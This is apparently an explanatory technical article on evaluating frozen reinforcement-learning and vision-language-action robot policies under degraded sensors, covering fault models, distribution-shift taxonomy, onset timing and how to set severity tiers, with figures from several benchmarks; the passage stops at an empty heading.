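# Testing reinforcement-learning policies with degraded sensors

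## What a degraded-sensor test measures

A degraded-sensor test measures how a robot's performance changes when its sensors degrade but its control policy, the trained function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, stays the same. The tester runs the policy with the sensors working as they did in training (the nominal condition), runs it again with one or more sensors noisy, dead, late or blocked (the degraded condition), and compares how well the robot does its task. Most policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Much of that training happens in simulators, where sensors fail only if someone programs them to. A high training score therefore does not show how the policy will behave when a sensor fails.

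### States, observations and actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate their problem with a car that finds its position by GPS and plans a route to a goal near a wall. That car is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its *state*, written s, is the full true situation: where the car is, its heading and speed, where the wall stands. Its *observation*, o, is the output of the GPS receiver, which may lie a few metres off. An *action*, a, is a setting of the steering and the throttle. After each action comes a *reward*, r, a number under rules that the designer chose: +10 for reaching the goal, say, −10 for hitting the wall, and a tiny deduction for every step on the way. The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole run, usually with later ones counting for less:

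G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of +10 on the fifth step adds 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, to the return. The *policy*, π(a|o), gives the probability of each action for a given observation. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected return.

A problem is *partially observable* when an observation does not pin down the state, which is normal with real sensors. The *observation mechanism*, p(o|s), gives the probability of each possible reading given the true state. A healthy GPS receiver's readings nearly all fall within a few metres of the true position. A constant error might shift them three metres east, and a dead receiver may always return the same meaningless value. A policy with memory can partly make up for bad readings. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*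 (2025), for instance, defines the policy over the whole record of past observations and actions. In such a record, a jump of forty metres in a tenth of a second is evidence that the car's GPS position is wrong. A constant offset present from the start causes no such jump in the GPS readings.

### Five things that can change

A faulty receiver is one of several ways in which the world can differ from training, and the literature has tended to call all of them "distribution shift". Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by writing out the probability of one complete step of interaction, where s′ is the state that follows:

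p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

The factors follow the order of events. The car is in some position, the receiver produces a reading, the policy picks an action, the car moves, and the policy receives a reward. The first factor is separate only at the start of a run, because every later state results from the previous step. That leaves five parts that can change. The table gives an example of each change for the GPS car, next to the one Wibowo and colleagues made in their experiments, in which an agent crosses a 30-by-30 grid to reach a target.

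| Part of the step | A change for the GPS car | The change in the grid experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Runs begin on the other side of the wall | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observation mechanism | Every GPS reading is 3 m too far east | The agent's local view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip rounds the network's outputs | The program rounds the network's outputs to fixed steps |
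| Dynamics | The road is wet and braking takes longer | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward | Hitting the wall costs less | The obstacle penalty falls from 10 to 1, the prize for the target likewise, and each move costs more |

On this definition, a distributional shift is a difference in the joint probability between two situations with the same policy parameters, and it requires a change in at least one of the five underlying rules. Data can look different without a shift. If the obstacles had always moved one cell per step, there would be no shift even though the scene changed at every step, because the rule stayed the same. The definition also separates causes from consequences. A car with a bad receiver ends up in odd places, so the states it visits change, but the tyres and the road behave exactly as before.

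Sensor degradation is a change to the observation mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues include changes of sensing, resolution, noise and corruption in this category, along with changes in a camera's position and angle. Noise that enters after the policy has chosen its action counts as a change of dynamics. A repainted background counts as a change of initial state, as does bad weather that is present from the start of a run. A smear on the lens would count as a sensor fault, but fog on the road would not, even if the two images looked much alike. The classification depends on what the tester includes in the state, so a test report has to specify what the state includes.

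A delayed reading depends on the car's earlier position, but p(o|s) depends only on its current one. The usual fix is to include the last few readings in the state. With a delay, the observation mechanism then returns an older entry from this buffer instead of the newest, so the fault is still a change to p(o|s).

The sorting shows how narrow many robustness claims are. Wibowo and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of policies under changed conditions and found that none had altered the observation mechanism. They chose the studies as illustrations, so the count doesn't estimate how rare such tests are across the field. But it does show that researchers can call a method "robust to distribution shift" without testing it with altered sensors.

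### Why the weights stay frozen

If a policy keeps learning during the test, its score reflects both how well the trained policy copes with the fault and how fast the training algorithm finds a way around it. Freezing the weights removes the second effect. This set-up is called zero-shot policy transfer, a term that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) uses for a formal class of problems. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as training on one set of tasks and measuring the return on another, with no fine-tuning or adaptation period in between. A degraded-sensor test instead keeps the task the same and changes the observation mechanism.

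Some networks with frozen weights can still adapt within a run by using memory carried from step to step. Wibowo and colleagues still classify such cases as a change between training and evaluation, since the parameters stay fixed. In a test, a policy with memory may do better in the tenth second of a fault than in the first, and clearing the memory between trials can give a different result from carrying it over.

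A policy with frozen weights can still end up in unfamiliar situations when a sensor degrades. Suppose a car has a wall to its west and its GPS reading shifts three metres to the east. In training, the car steered away when it was two metres from the wall. Now the GPS places it five metres away at that point, so it drives on. A second later it is half a metre from the wall and at a bad angle, a position the trained policy had hardly ever reached. Even if the GPS recovered at that instant, the policy would have to act from a state in which it had little or no practice, which makes further wrong actions more likely.

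*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when a policy learns by copying an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, whereas independent errors would average one per run. The result does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from its own experience and so practises recovering from its ordinary mistakes. But if the sensors worked in every training run, the policy has not practised recovering from the mistakes that a broken sensor causes.

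The same paper gives a more favourable bound, which may be more useful here. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over afterwards. Then the extra cost of the whole run is at most uTε. Where the car can recover within a few steps, u is small. The slipped reading has almost no effect in an empty car park but can end the run beside a wall. Counting how often a fault changes the policy's action would miss this difference, so a tester has to score whole runs.

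### The mirrored camera

An alarm that triggers when the statistics of the sensor readings change can miss a degraded sensor. Wibowo and colleagues give a small example. A robot starts on either the left or the right, and its camera shows which. Before the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.7 and the image is correct. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the image is mirrored, so the camera still shows left with probability 0.7.

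| True side and image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, image shows left | 0.7 | 0 |
| On the right, image shows right | 0.3 | 0 |
| On the right, image shows left | 0 | 0.7 |
| On the left, image shows right | 0 | 0.3 |

The rows in which the image shows left add up to 0.7 both before and after the shift, so the distribution of observations is unchanged. The joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely, since none of the earlier pairings still occur. Suppose the robot's task is to cross to the other side, and its policy drives right whenever the image shows left. The shift takes this policy from always correct to always wrong. The mirroring can be detected from the images only once the robot moves and the scene slides in the wrong direction.

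The change in the camera was hidden only because the starting positions changed at the same time. If the robot had still started on the left with probability 0.7, the mirrored camera would have shown left only 30 per cent of the time, and counting the readings would have revealed the change. In a test, the experimenter can hold the starting states fixed, so that only the sensor differs, and can log the true state next to the reading, both of which are easy in a simulator.

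### Average loss, worst case and recovery

People who ask whether a policy is robust to bad sensors may want any of three numbers. A degraded-sensor test supplies the average loss under random faults:

average loss = E[G, nominal] − E[G, degraded]

The expectation averages over starting states, any randomness in the policy, and faults drawn from a distribution that the tester chose beforehand, independently of the policy. For someone who runs a fleet of such cars, this is the performance they can expect to lose when receivers drift in the stated way. The result applies only to that kind of fault at that strength, which is why testers fix named severity tiers. Because it is an average, it can also hide a rare reading that would be disastrous at the wrong moment.

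Worst-case loss is studied in a separate line of work, which Zhang and colleagues formalized in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s) around it. The policy acts on ν(s), while the environment evolves from s. The strongest adversary is the one that gives the policy being tested its lowest expected return, so no p(o|s) fixed in advance can describe it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy trained with the common algorithm PPO had an average return of 3,168 per run with clean readings, 2,915 with random noise and 734 under the strongest attack, with the same limit on the size of the error in both degraded tests. Random noise reduced the return by 8 per cent, less than the ordinary spread between runs, while the strongest attack reduced it by 77 per cent. The measured loss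 depends on how thorough the search for attacks is. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran 2,328 trained attackers against each policy, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. They found that the attacker settings that did most damage to one policy were often weak against another, so testing with only a few attackers can make a policy look safer than it is.

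A good worst-case result does not show that a policy will do well in the average case, at least when the result covers only the attacks that were tried. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used random noise as a stand-in for sensor error and measured how far it pushed a driving policy's actions. The deviation stayed within 0.15 for the paper's own method but sometimes exceeded 0.2 for a rival method that also aims at robustness. The paper concludes that the rival's robustness carries over poorly to random noise. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a few large deviations in the actions and no loss of return, but it is a reason to run the random test as well.

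The remaining measure is recovery through further training, which is weak evidence about the original policy, as the grid experiments of Wibowo and colleagues show. They shifted the agent's view by one cell after 250 episodes and continued training for another 150. With DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, the success rate fell from 0.96 to a low of 0.17 and ended at 0.61. With PPO it fell from 0.73 to 0.54 and ended at 0.90, higher than before the shift, most likely because PPO was still improving when the shift came. The paper reports the immediate impact separately, and for DQN it is only −0.016. But the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. If a failure replaced a success in four runs out of five, the average change would be exactly −0.016, whether the policy had become slightly worse or had stopped working.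 Running the frozen policy from episode 250 for a few hundred episodes with the shifted view would have distinguished these cases.

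## Choosing sensor faults and simulating them

A driving policy that copes with a GPS receiver reading three metres too far east may still crash the car when the receiver freezes or its readings arrive late. A tester therefore has to decide which faults to include and write each one into the simulator. The table lists seven common faults. In the formulas, oₜ is the reading a healthy sensor would give at step t, and õₜ is the reading the policy receives.

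| Fault | Formula | Typical cause | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | õₜ = oₜ + εₜ, with a new εₜ from N(0, σ²) at each step | Electrical interference, vibration | Whether small random errors upset the actions |
| Constant offset | õₜ = oₜ + b | Poor calibration, a bent mount | Whether the policy can correct a lasting error from other channels |
| Slow drift | õₜ = oₜ + bₜ, where bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ηₜ and ηₜ is a small random step | A gyroscope that warms up | Whether performance holds late in a long run |
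| Stuck value | õₜ = oₖ from step k onward | A crashed driver that keeps sending its last reading | Whether a plausible but outdated reading misleads the policy |
| Dropout | õₜ = mₜoₜ + (1 − mₜ)c, where mₜ is 0 for a missing reading and 1 otherwise | A loose cable, a lost data packet | Whether the policy can manage with the other channels |
| Delay | õₜ = oₜ₋ₙ | Slow image processing, a busy network | Whether corrections that come n steps late make the motion unstable |
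| Occlusion | õₜ = (1 − M)oₜ + Mc for each pixel, where M is 1 in the blocked area | Mud on the lens | Whether the policy needs the blocked part of the image |

Noise, offset and drift all add an error to the reading, but the errors behave differently over time. Suppose a parked car's GPS readings scatter by 2 m. A policy that averages its last 16 readings cuts the scatter to 0.5 m, because averaging reduces random error by the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not reduce a 3 m offset, so the policy needs another channel to correct it, such as a camera that shows a nearby wall. Drift builds up gradually. If each step adds a random error of 1 cm, the typical total error is 10 cm after 100 steps and 1 m after 10,000, so a short run hardly tests the policy against drift.

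Delaying position readings has the same effect as a constant offset while the car drives straight at a constant speed. At 20 m/s, a reading that is 0.1 s old places the car 2 m behind its true position. When the car turns or brakes, the error changes with the motion, and a policy that steers by old positions can overcorrect and start to weave. If the delay is n steps, the programmer also has to choose what the policy receives during the first n steps, before any reading is old enough. Repeating the first reading is simplest.

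An occlusion mask stays at a fixed place in the image, as dirt on the lens would. A box in front of the target may block the same pixels at first, but because it is part of the scene, a robot with a wrist camera can move the camera to see around it.

In the basic formulas, a fault is equally likely everywhere, but real faults often depend on the situation. For example, GPS errors grow beside tall buildings. A tester can model this by making σ or m depend on the true state.

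Testers can reuse existing code for some of this work. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL suite with *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). The suite adds adjustable versions of eight practical difficulties to an existing set of simulated control tasks. These include delayed sensors and partial observability, as well as several that have little to do with sensing, such as safety constraints and badly specified rewards. The researchers trained D4PG and DMPO, two of the strongest algorithms of the time, on tasks that ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. When they combined several difficulties in one environment, both algorithms failed quickly, even at mild settings.

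That finding provides little evidence about frozen policies, because by default the paper scored each policy under the conditions in which it had trained, on the grounds that a real system has no separate training environment. The scores therefore measure how hard it is to learn with these difficulties. The combined result also can't show how much of the failure came from the sensors. The code is still useful for a degraded-sensor test, since a tester can train a policy without the difficulties and switch them on afterwards.

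### Coding a missing reading

In the dropout formula, c is the value that replaces a missing reading, and the choice of c can make the same dropout mild or severe. Many programs rescale each channel by subtracting its average in training and dividing by its spread before passing it to the policy network. For example, a walking robot's torso height might average 1.25 m with a spread of 0.05 m. If the simulator writes a zero before rescaling, the network receives (0 − 1.25)/0.05 = −25, which is far outside the range of values in training. If the simulator writes a zero after rescaling, the network receives 0, which represents a height of exactly 1.25 m. This false reading does little harm while the robot's torso is near its average height.

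For a joint that swings equally far in both directions, the average is close to zero, so the two codings are nearly the same. A tester who writes zeros before rescaling could conclude that the policy depends more on torso height than on the joint, only because the average height is far from zero. The averages and spreads also have to stay fixed during the test, because some programs update them with every new reading and a run full of zeros would shift them.

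A flag can distinguish a missing reading from an average one. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) set missing readings to zero after rescaling and gave the policy extra inputs that marked which readings were missing. Their policies could learn what the flags meant because they trained with failing sensors. A policy trained only with healthy sensors usually has no input for a flag. If it has one, the flag's value stayed constant throughout training, so the network never learned how to respond to a change. Changing the flag during a test therefore adds a second disturbance to the missing reading.

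The program can also repeat the last good reading, which turns a dropout into a short stuck-value fault. The choice is best based on how the real device behaves. For example, if the device's driver sends zeros when the cable comes loose, the test should use zeros at the same point in the program.

### How long an outage lasts

The simplest dropout test removes each reading with a fixed probability at every step, independently of the others. Real outages tend to last, and one broken power line can disable every sensor on it. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues model both effects with two layers of on-off switches. Each sensor has its own switch, z, and each group of sensors that share a cable or a power line has a switch, y. A reading reaches the policy only when both are on:

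x = z · y

Each switch is a two-state Markov chain, which means that its next position depends only on its present one. A switch that is on fails with probability p at each step, and a switch that is off recovers with probability r. Let u be the uptime, the share of steps on which the switch is on. Over a long run, failures and recoveries must be equally frequent, which gives the uptime:

u · p = (1 − u) · r, so u = r/(p + r)

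An outage ends with probability r at each step, so it lasts 1/r steps on average. The probability that the switch is on at the next step is 1 − p if it is on now and r if it is off now. The difference between these probabilities, 1 − p − r, is the correlation between the switch's states at successive steps.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues divided the readings into three groups in their experiments. They gave each sensor a failure probability of 0.01 and each group a failure probability of 0.55, with a recovery probability of 0.90 for both. A sensor's own switch is on for 0.90/0.91 = 98.9 per cent of the steps, and its group's switch for 0.90/1.45 = 62.1 per cent. The sensor works only when both switches are on, and since they are independent, that happens 0.989 × 0.621 = 61 per cent of the time. The paper reports an "effective recovery rate" of 60 per cent, which is close to this uptime, but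 its own formula for that rate gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 per cent.

The paper describes the failures as temporally persistent, but with these settings most group outages last a single step. The average is 1/0.90 = 1.1 steps, and only one in a hundred lasts longer than two. The correlation between successive steps is 1 − 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.45, so a group is more likely to work at the next step if it is out now (90 per cent) than if it is working now (45 per cent). On nine out of ten steps with a group outage, the group's switch was on one step earlier, so a policy that remembers a single step can fill most of the gaps. The paper's appendix lists the network and training settings but no other failure probabilities and no outage lengths. The training experiment, in which policies with various kinds of memory learned under these failures, therefore provides little evidence about long outages.

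A tester can make group outages longer without changing the uptime by shrinking both group probabilities by the same factor. For an average outage of L steps and an uptime of u, the recovery probability is r = 1/L and the failure probability is p = r(1 − u)/u. With L = 50 and the same group uptime of 62.1 per cent, r is 0.02 and p is 0.0122. The sensors' own switches can stay as they were.

| | Flicker | Long outages |
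|---|---|---|
| Group failure and recovery probabilities | 0.55 and 0.90 | 0.0122 and 0.02 |
| Uptime of one sensor | 61% | 61% |
| Average group outage | 1.1 steps | 50 steps |
| Correlation between successive steps of a group | −0.45 | 0.97 |
| Steps with all three groups out | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Average length of such a blackout | 1 step | 17 steps |

For a robot that chooses 50 actions a second, a blackout of 17 steps lasts about a third of a second, which may be long enough for it to fall over. Long outages also make uptime vary more between runs. Over 1,000 steps, a group's uptime varies by about 1 percentage point with flicker and about 12 points with long outages. A tester who uses long outages therefore needs more runs, and should give every policy the same outage schedule. Reporting uptime without outage length is not enough, even though the average loss in the theoretical bound of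 Vogt-Lowell and colleagues depends on uptime and not on outage length.

### Faults from the start and faults in mid-run

A fault can affect the first observation or begin while the robot is moving. The best controlled experiments on this difference use simulated robot arms whose policies learned largely by imitating demonstrations. Many of these are vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The experiments are useful for designing tests, but their numbers may not hold for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

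*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It defines 22 changes that are in place before the run and 20 that a trigger introduces during it, and it tests 17 policies on eight tasks. The changes during the run lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points, but that average covers moved objects, obstacles and reworded instructions as well as sensor faults. The benchmark's categories also mix sensor faults with other changes. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's score of 63.1 per cent in the "Environment" category is the average of 38.3 per cent with a moving camera, 56.7 with a camera dropout and 94.2 with a change of lighting or exposure.

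The next table separates out the camera and sensor changes for five of the policies. It gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Degraded images include noise, blur and compression artefacts.

| Policy | No change | Camera moved before start | Camera moved mid-run | Degraded images from start | Camera dropout mid-run | Lost, repeated or frozen frames mid-run | Brief delay mid-run |
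|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 15.4 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 | 79.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 91.7 | 65.8 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 86.7 | 39.2 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 88.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 38.3 | 75.8 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 87.5 |

A tester needs several faults because a policy that handles one well can fail with another. FastWAM coped with a camera dropout better than the other four policies, but it almost always failed with degraded images, which barely affected the others.

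All five policies did better when the camera moved during a run than when it had moved before the start. The timing may not explain this, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The mid-run change can be a shake or a drift as well as a lasting shift, it may end before the run does, and the benchmark sets the size of each change separately for each task.

In a side experiment close to a pure stuck-value test, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the camera images for about an eighth of a normal run and left everything else intact. Success fell from 97 to about 48 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, but only from 93 to about 86 per cent for π0.5. The experiment is also relevant to deciding how to code a missing image. During a camera dropout, π0.5 succeeded in 65.8 per cent of runs with the faulty stream and in 83.8 per cent when it received a frozen image from just before the fault. Three other policies also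 did better with the frozen image, one of them only slightly, while OpenVLA-OFT did worse.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a mid-run change by running each of 8,000 cases twice. The two runs share the task, the starting state, the random seed and every action until the gripper comes near the target. One then continues undisturbed, while the other receives a change that lasts to the end. Across 14 policies, success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 points, again averaged over very different changes. Averaged over the policies, it fell by about 28 points with a shifted camera or noisy images, about 6 with changes in lighting, background and clutter, and about 34 when the target object or its destination was moved. FastWAM did badly with noise here too, with its success rate falling from 43.4 to 0.3 per cent.

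In 1,000 camera cases, the same researchers also shifted the camera before the first image. The policy X-VLA succeeded in 68.2 per cent of runs with the original view, 1.3 per cent with the early shift and 12.4 per cent with the late one. For π0.5 the figures were 79.5, 51.3 and 55.3 per cent. A robot that starts with a good view can get close to its target before the view changes. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with the original view and with the late shift, but failed with the early one. In 74 of those, the early shift kept the arm from ever coming within 18 cm of the target. Across three policies, however, 84 cases went the other way, with a policy succeeding after the early shift and failing after the late one.

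An early shift alters the whole run, so the early and late runs do not share a history. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, dealt with this by adding a third run. In the CALVIN benchmark, a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row. All three runs are identical until one of the instructions begins. In the Base run nothing changes. In the Pre run the change arrives as the instruction begins, and in the Mid run the same change usually arrives when the gripper is within 6 cm of the object. The total loss then splits into two parts:

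Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

Pre − Base is the effect of working under the change for the whole instruction, and Mid − Pre is the effect of the change arriving late. With a camera shift, X-VLA succeeded in 82.8 per cent of Base runs, 49.4 per cent of Pre runs and 63.8 per cent of Mid runs. The 19.0-point drop from Base to Mid therefore combines a 33.4-point loss from the changed view with a 14.4-point gain from the change arriving late.

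Across ten policies, the changes that Pakdamansavoji calls perceptual lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived late. Late arrival made no detectable difference for moved objects, obstacles or disturbances of the robot itself (−0.6 points, 95 per cent interval −2.2 to 0.9). The perceptual category also includes lighting, textures and distracting objects, so the 5.4 points don't measure the effect for sensor faults alone. But when sensor noise was considered separately, all ten policies did better if it came late.

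The likely reason is that the robot had less left to do. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the perceptual change, every policy did worse than in the Mid run, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. If progress alone explained the difference, these rewound runs should have done as well as the Pre runs, but they came within 3 points for only three policies, mostly because a rewound run has fewer steps left. An exploratory test with three policies also found that sensor noise did most of its damage when it began before the gripper touched the object. "Mid-run" is therefore too vague to describe when a fault began.

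An arm that is halfway through a reach needs less from its camera, so a late fault does less harm. A walking robot may not benefit in the same way, because it collects reward at every step and is never close to finishing its task. A late onset can also make its score misleading. If the fault begins at step 500 of 1,000 and the robot falls immediately, it still keeps about half of its usual return. Counting the return only from the onset, in both the degraded and nominal runs, avoids this problem.

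## Setting the severity tiers

A severity tier is a named level of degradation that stays the same for every policy in the test. For the GPS car, the tier "mild" might be a constant 1 m eastward offset, applied only to the GPS position, from the first step to the last. This description specifies the type of fault, the channel, the magnitude and the timing. If the tester leaves any of the four unspecified, two laboratories can report scores for the same tier after running different tests.

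The type of fault can change by accident as severity rises. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 changes to simulated robot arms, each at three tiers. One of the changes removes proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. At the lowest tier, the readings go missing with a probability of 0.1 and the program repeats the previous ones. At the middle tier the probability is 0.5 and the program writes zeros instead, and at the top tier every reading is zero. One policy, TBD-VLA, succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs at the lowest tier, 39.5 at the middle one and 0.5 at the top. The drop from 68.0 to 39.5 could come from the more frequent gaps or from the zeros, and the scores can't separate them. (Most of the robot arms in this section again run vision-language-action policies, so their scores bear only on test design.)

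Severity tiers can also increase two faults together. In a side study, Zhang and colleagues combined noise with a standard deviation of 24, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, with a mask over 8 per cent of the image. Their harder setting raised the noise to 36 and the mask to 16 per cent. This approach suits a camera that fails in both ways at once, but the two scores alone do not show which fault caused the difference between them.

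The tier for an intermittent fault has to specify how often the fault starts and how long it lasts, the two settings that *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* varies for stuck and dropped sensors. A fault that begins mid-run also needs a rule for when it starts. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) starts each image fault at a random point between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through a nominal run from the same starting state, and uses the same onset for every method it compares. The effect of onset time varies between policies. In exploratory runs with sensor noise at four times the usual strength, Pakdamansavoji found that a late start avoided 53 to 67 per cent of the loss from an early start for five policies, but only 8 to 13 per cent for four others.

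### Three ways to set the magnitude

The simplest method is to state the magnitude in raw units. Chen and colleagues add noise to the joint angles with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 radians, which is about 0.6, 1.7 or 2.9 degrees. Anyone can reproduce these tiers and compare them with another benchmark's, which is useful because labels such as "severe" have no common meaning. For example, *LIBERO-MOR* and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues build on the same tabletop tasks, but their pixel noise differs widely. The strongest noise in *LIBERO-MOR* has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the brightness range, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255, while the milder of Zhang and colleagues' two settings is 24.

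Raw units are less helpful for comparing channels. An error of 0.05 may be large for a joint angle in radians but negligible for a joint velocity in radians per second. A tester can put both errors on one scale by dividing each by the channel's standard deviation when the sensors work. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that estimate one quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. Those models don't control anything, but the scale also works for policies. It has 20 equal steps, and the top step for a constant offset is three standard deviations. The walking robot's torso height has a standard deviation of 5 cm, so its top offset is 15 cm.

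This method's weakness is that the spread depends on what the robot was doing as well as on the sensor. A car in a car park might have a spread of 20 m in its GPS position, and a car crossing a city might have a spread of 2 km. An error of three spreads would then be 60 m for the first car and 6 km for the second, even though their receivers are identical. For the same reason, if a tester calculates the spread from each policy's own training data, different policies get different errors under the same tier. The tester can avoid this by calculating the spread once, from a shared set of nominal runs.

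Some faults don't fit a severity scale based on spread. Brandt and colleagues simulate a stuck sensor by replacing the whole channel with a constant, which they move further from the average as severity rises. At the lowest step the constant is close to the average and looks plausible, but the channel carries no information at any step. The scale therefore measures how unusual the stuck value is, not how much information is lost.

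The remaining method takes the magnitudes from errors measured on the real device. Suppose a tester drives the car along a surveyed route and finds that the GPS error stays below 2 m half the time and below 5 m for 95 per cent of the time, and reaches 15 m beside tall buildings. Offsets of 2, 5 and 15 m then represent an ordinary error, a bad one and the worst recorded. This gives the tiers a practical meaning, but it requires the device and a way to measure its errors, and benchmark designers often have neither. *SEAR* (2026), for example, starts its tiers for robot arms with camera twists of 2 and 5 degrees, and does not claim that its magnitudes match drift measured on real robots. Where measurements exist, they are the best basis for choosing the tiers. The report can still give the result in raw units and include the number of spreads so that readers can compare channels.

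### A common scale: LIBERO-CTRL

A tier may have to cover a fault with several parameters, such as an image that is noisy, blurred and heavily compressed. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, solve this with a common scale in their benchmark LIBERO-CTRL, which applies six kinds of change to the same starting states, separately and together. They divide each parameter's offset, Δp, by a fixed scale, σ, and treat the results as the components of a vector. The severity r is the length of that vector:

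uᵢ = Δpᵢ/σᵢ and r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The three tiers use vectors of length 2, 4 and 8. The table lists each parameter's scale and the change at length 8 when the vector contains only that parameter.

| Kind of change | Scale σ | Change at length 8 | Basis of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pixel noise 2.6/255; blur 0.25 pixels; JPEG quality 0.42 halvings; motion blur 0.75 pixels | 20.4/255; 2 pixels; quality from 100 to 10; 6 pixels | Predefined physical ranges |
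| Camera | Azimuth 3.48°; elevation 4.77°; distance 6.4 cm; aim point 1.95 cm and 1.33 cm | 27.9°; 38.2°; 51.2 cm; 15.6 cm and 10.6 cm | Predefined physical ranges |
| Lighting | Intensity 0.25 doublings; warmth 0.19; green tint 0.10; ambient light 0.25; angle of the light 7.5° | Factors of 4, 2.8, 1.7 and 4; 60° | Predefined physical ranges |
| Robot's starting pose | Gripper position 2.57 cm; rotation 3.94° | 20.6 cm; 31.5° | Spacing between the benchmark's standard starting poses |
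| Execution of commands | Gain 0.014 doublings; bias 0.74%; misalignment 0.90°; lag 16 ms; noise 2.35% | +8.3%; 5.95%; 7.17°; 130 ms; 18.8% | Measured tracking error: about 10, 20 and 40 mm at the three tiers |

The sixth kind is rewording the instruction. Rewording has no magnitude, so its tiers are categories. The first tier changes the vocabulary, the second changes local structure as well, and the third uses new sentence frames.

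If only the pixel noise changes, its standard deviation is 5.1/255 at length 2, 10.2/255 at length 4 and 20.4/255 at length 8. (The paper rounds the scale to 2.6, so multiplying the rounded figure by 8 gives slightly more than 20.4.) A vector of length 8 can also combine noise of 10.2/255, blur of 1 pixel, JPEG quality of about 32 and motion blur of 3 pixels. Each of these is four scales from normal, so the vector's length is √(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8.

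Sawada and Kasahara prepared ten vectors for each kind of change and each tier. The ten vectors have the same length but point in different directions, so the score for "sensor, length 8" is an average over different mixtures of noise, blur and compression. To measure the effect of noise alone, a tester needs a vector that changes only the noise parameter.

### Why equal lengths are not equally hard

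The policy UniVLA succeeded in 93.9 per cent of nominal runs. At length 8, it succeeded in 88.8 per cent of runs with changed lighting and 3.8 per cent with a changed camera. The two changes have the same length only because of how the researchers chose the scales. If they had doubled every camera scale, the camera would move twice as far at length 8, but the tier would have the same name. The scales are also not based on what the task needs. Making the light four times as strong leaves the bowl in the same part of the image, but swinging the camera 28 degrees around the table moves everything in the image, so a policy that has learned to link image positions to arm movements will reach for the wrong place.

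In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch when they tested the policy GR00T N1.5 on four household tasks. Their middle camera tier, with rotations of up to 6 degrees, and their mildest blur tier each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. They use tier numbers only to rank severity within one kind of fault.

Adjusting each fault until it lowers one policy's performance by the same amount makes the tiers equally hard only for that policy. With the mildest motion blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, UniVLA succeeded in only 4.0 per cent of runs, while TBD-VLA stayed between 64.5 and 66.5 per cent at all three blur tiers. No single set of blur strengths could be equally hard for both. Wang and colleagues chose their magnitudes without running any policy. They checked that the images rendered properly and that the starting states were valid, then froze the tiers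 before the scored runs. For camera rotation, they drew one random direction per episode and used it at all three tiers, so that only the size of the rotation changed.

Comparing two policies at the same tier is safe, but concluding that a policy is more sensitive to the camera than to the joint sensors is safe only if the real device is likely to produce the amount of degradation used for each sensor.

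### The bottom and top of the scale

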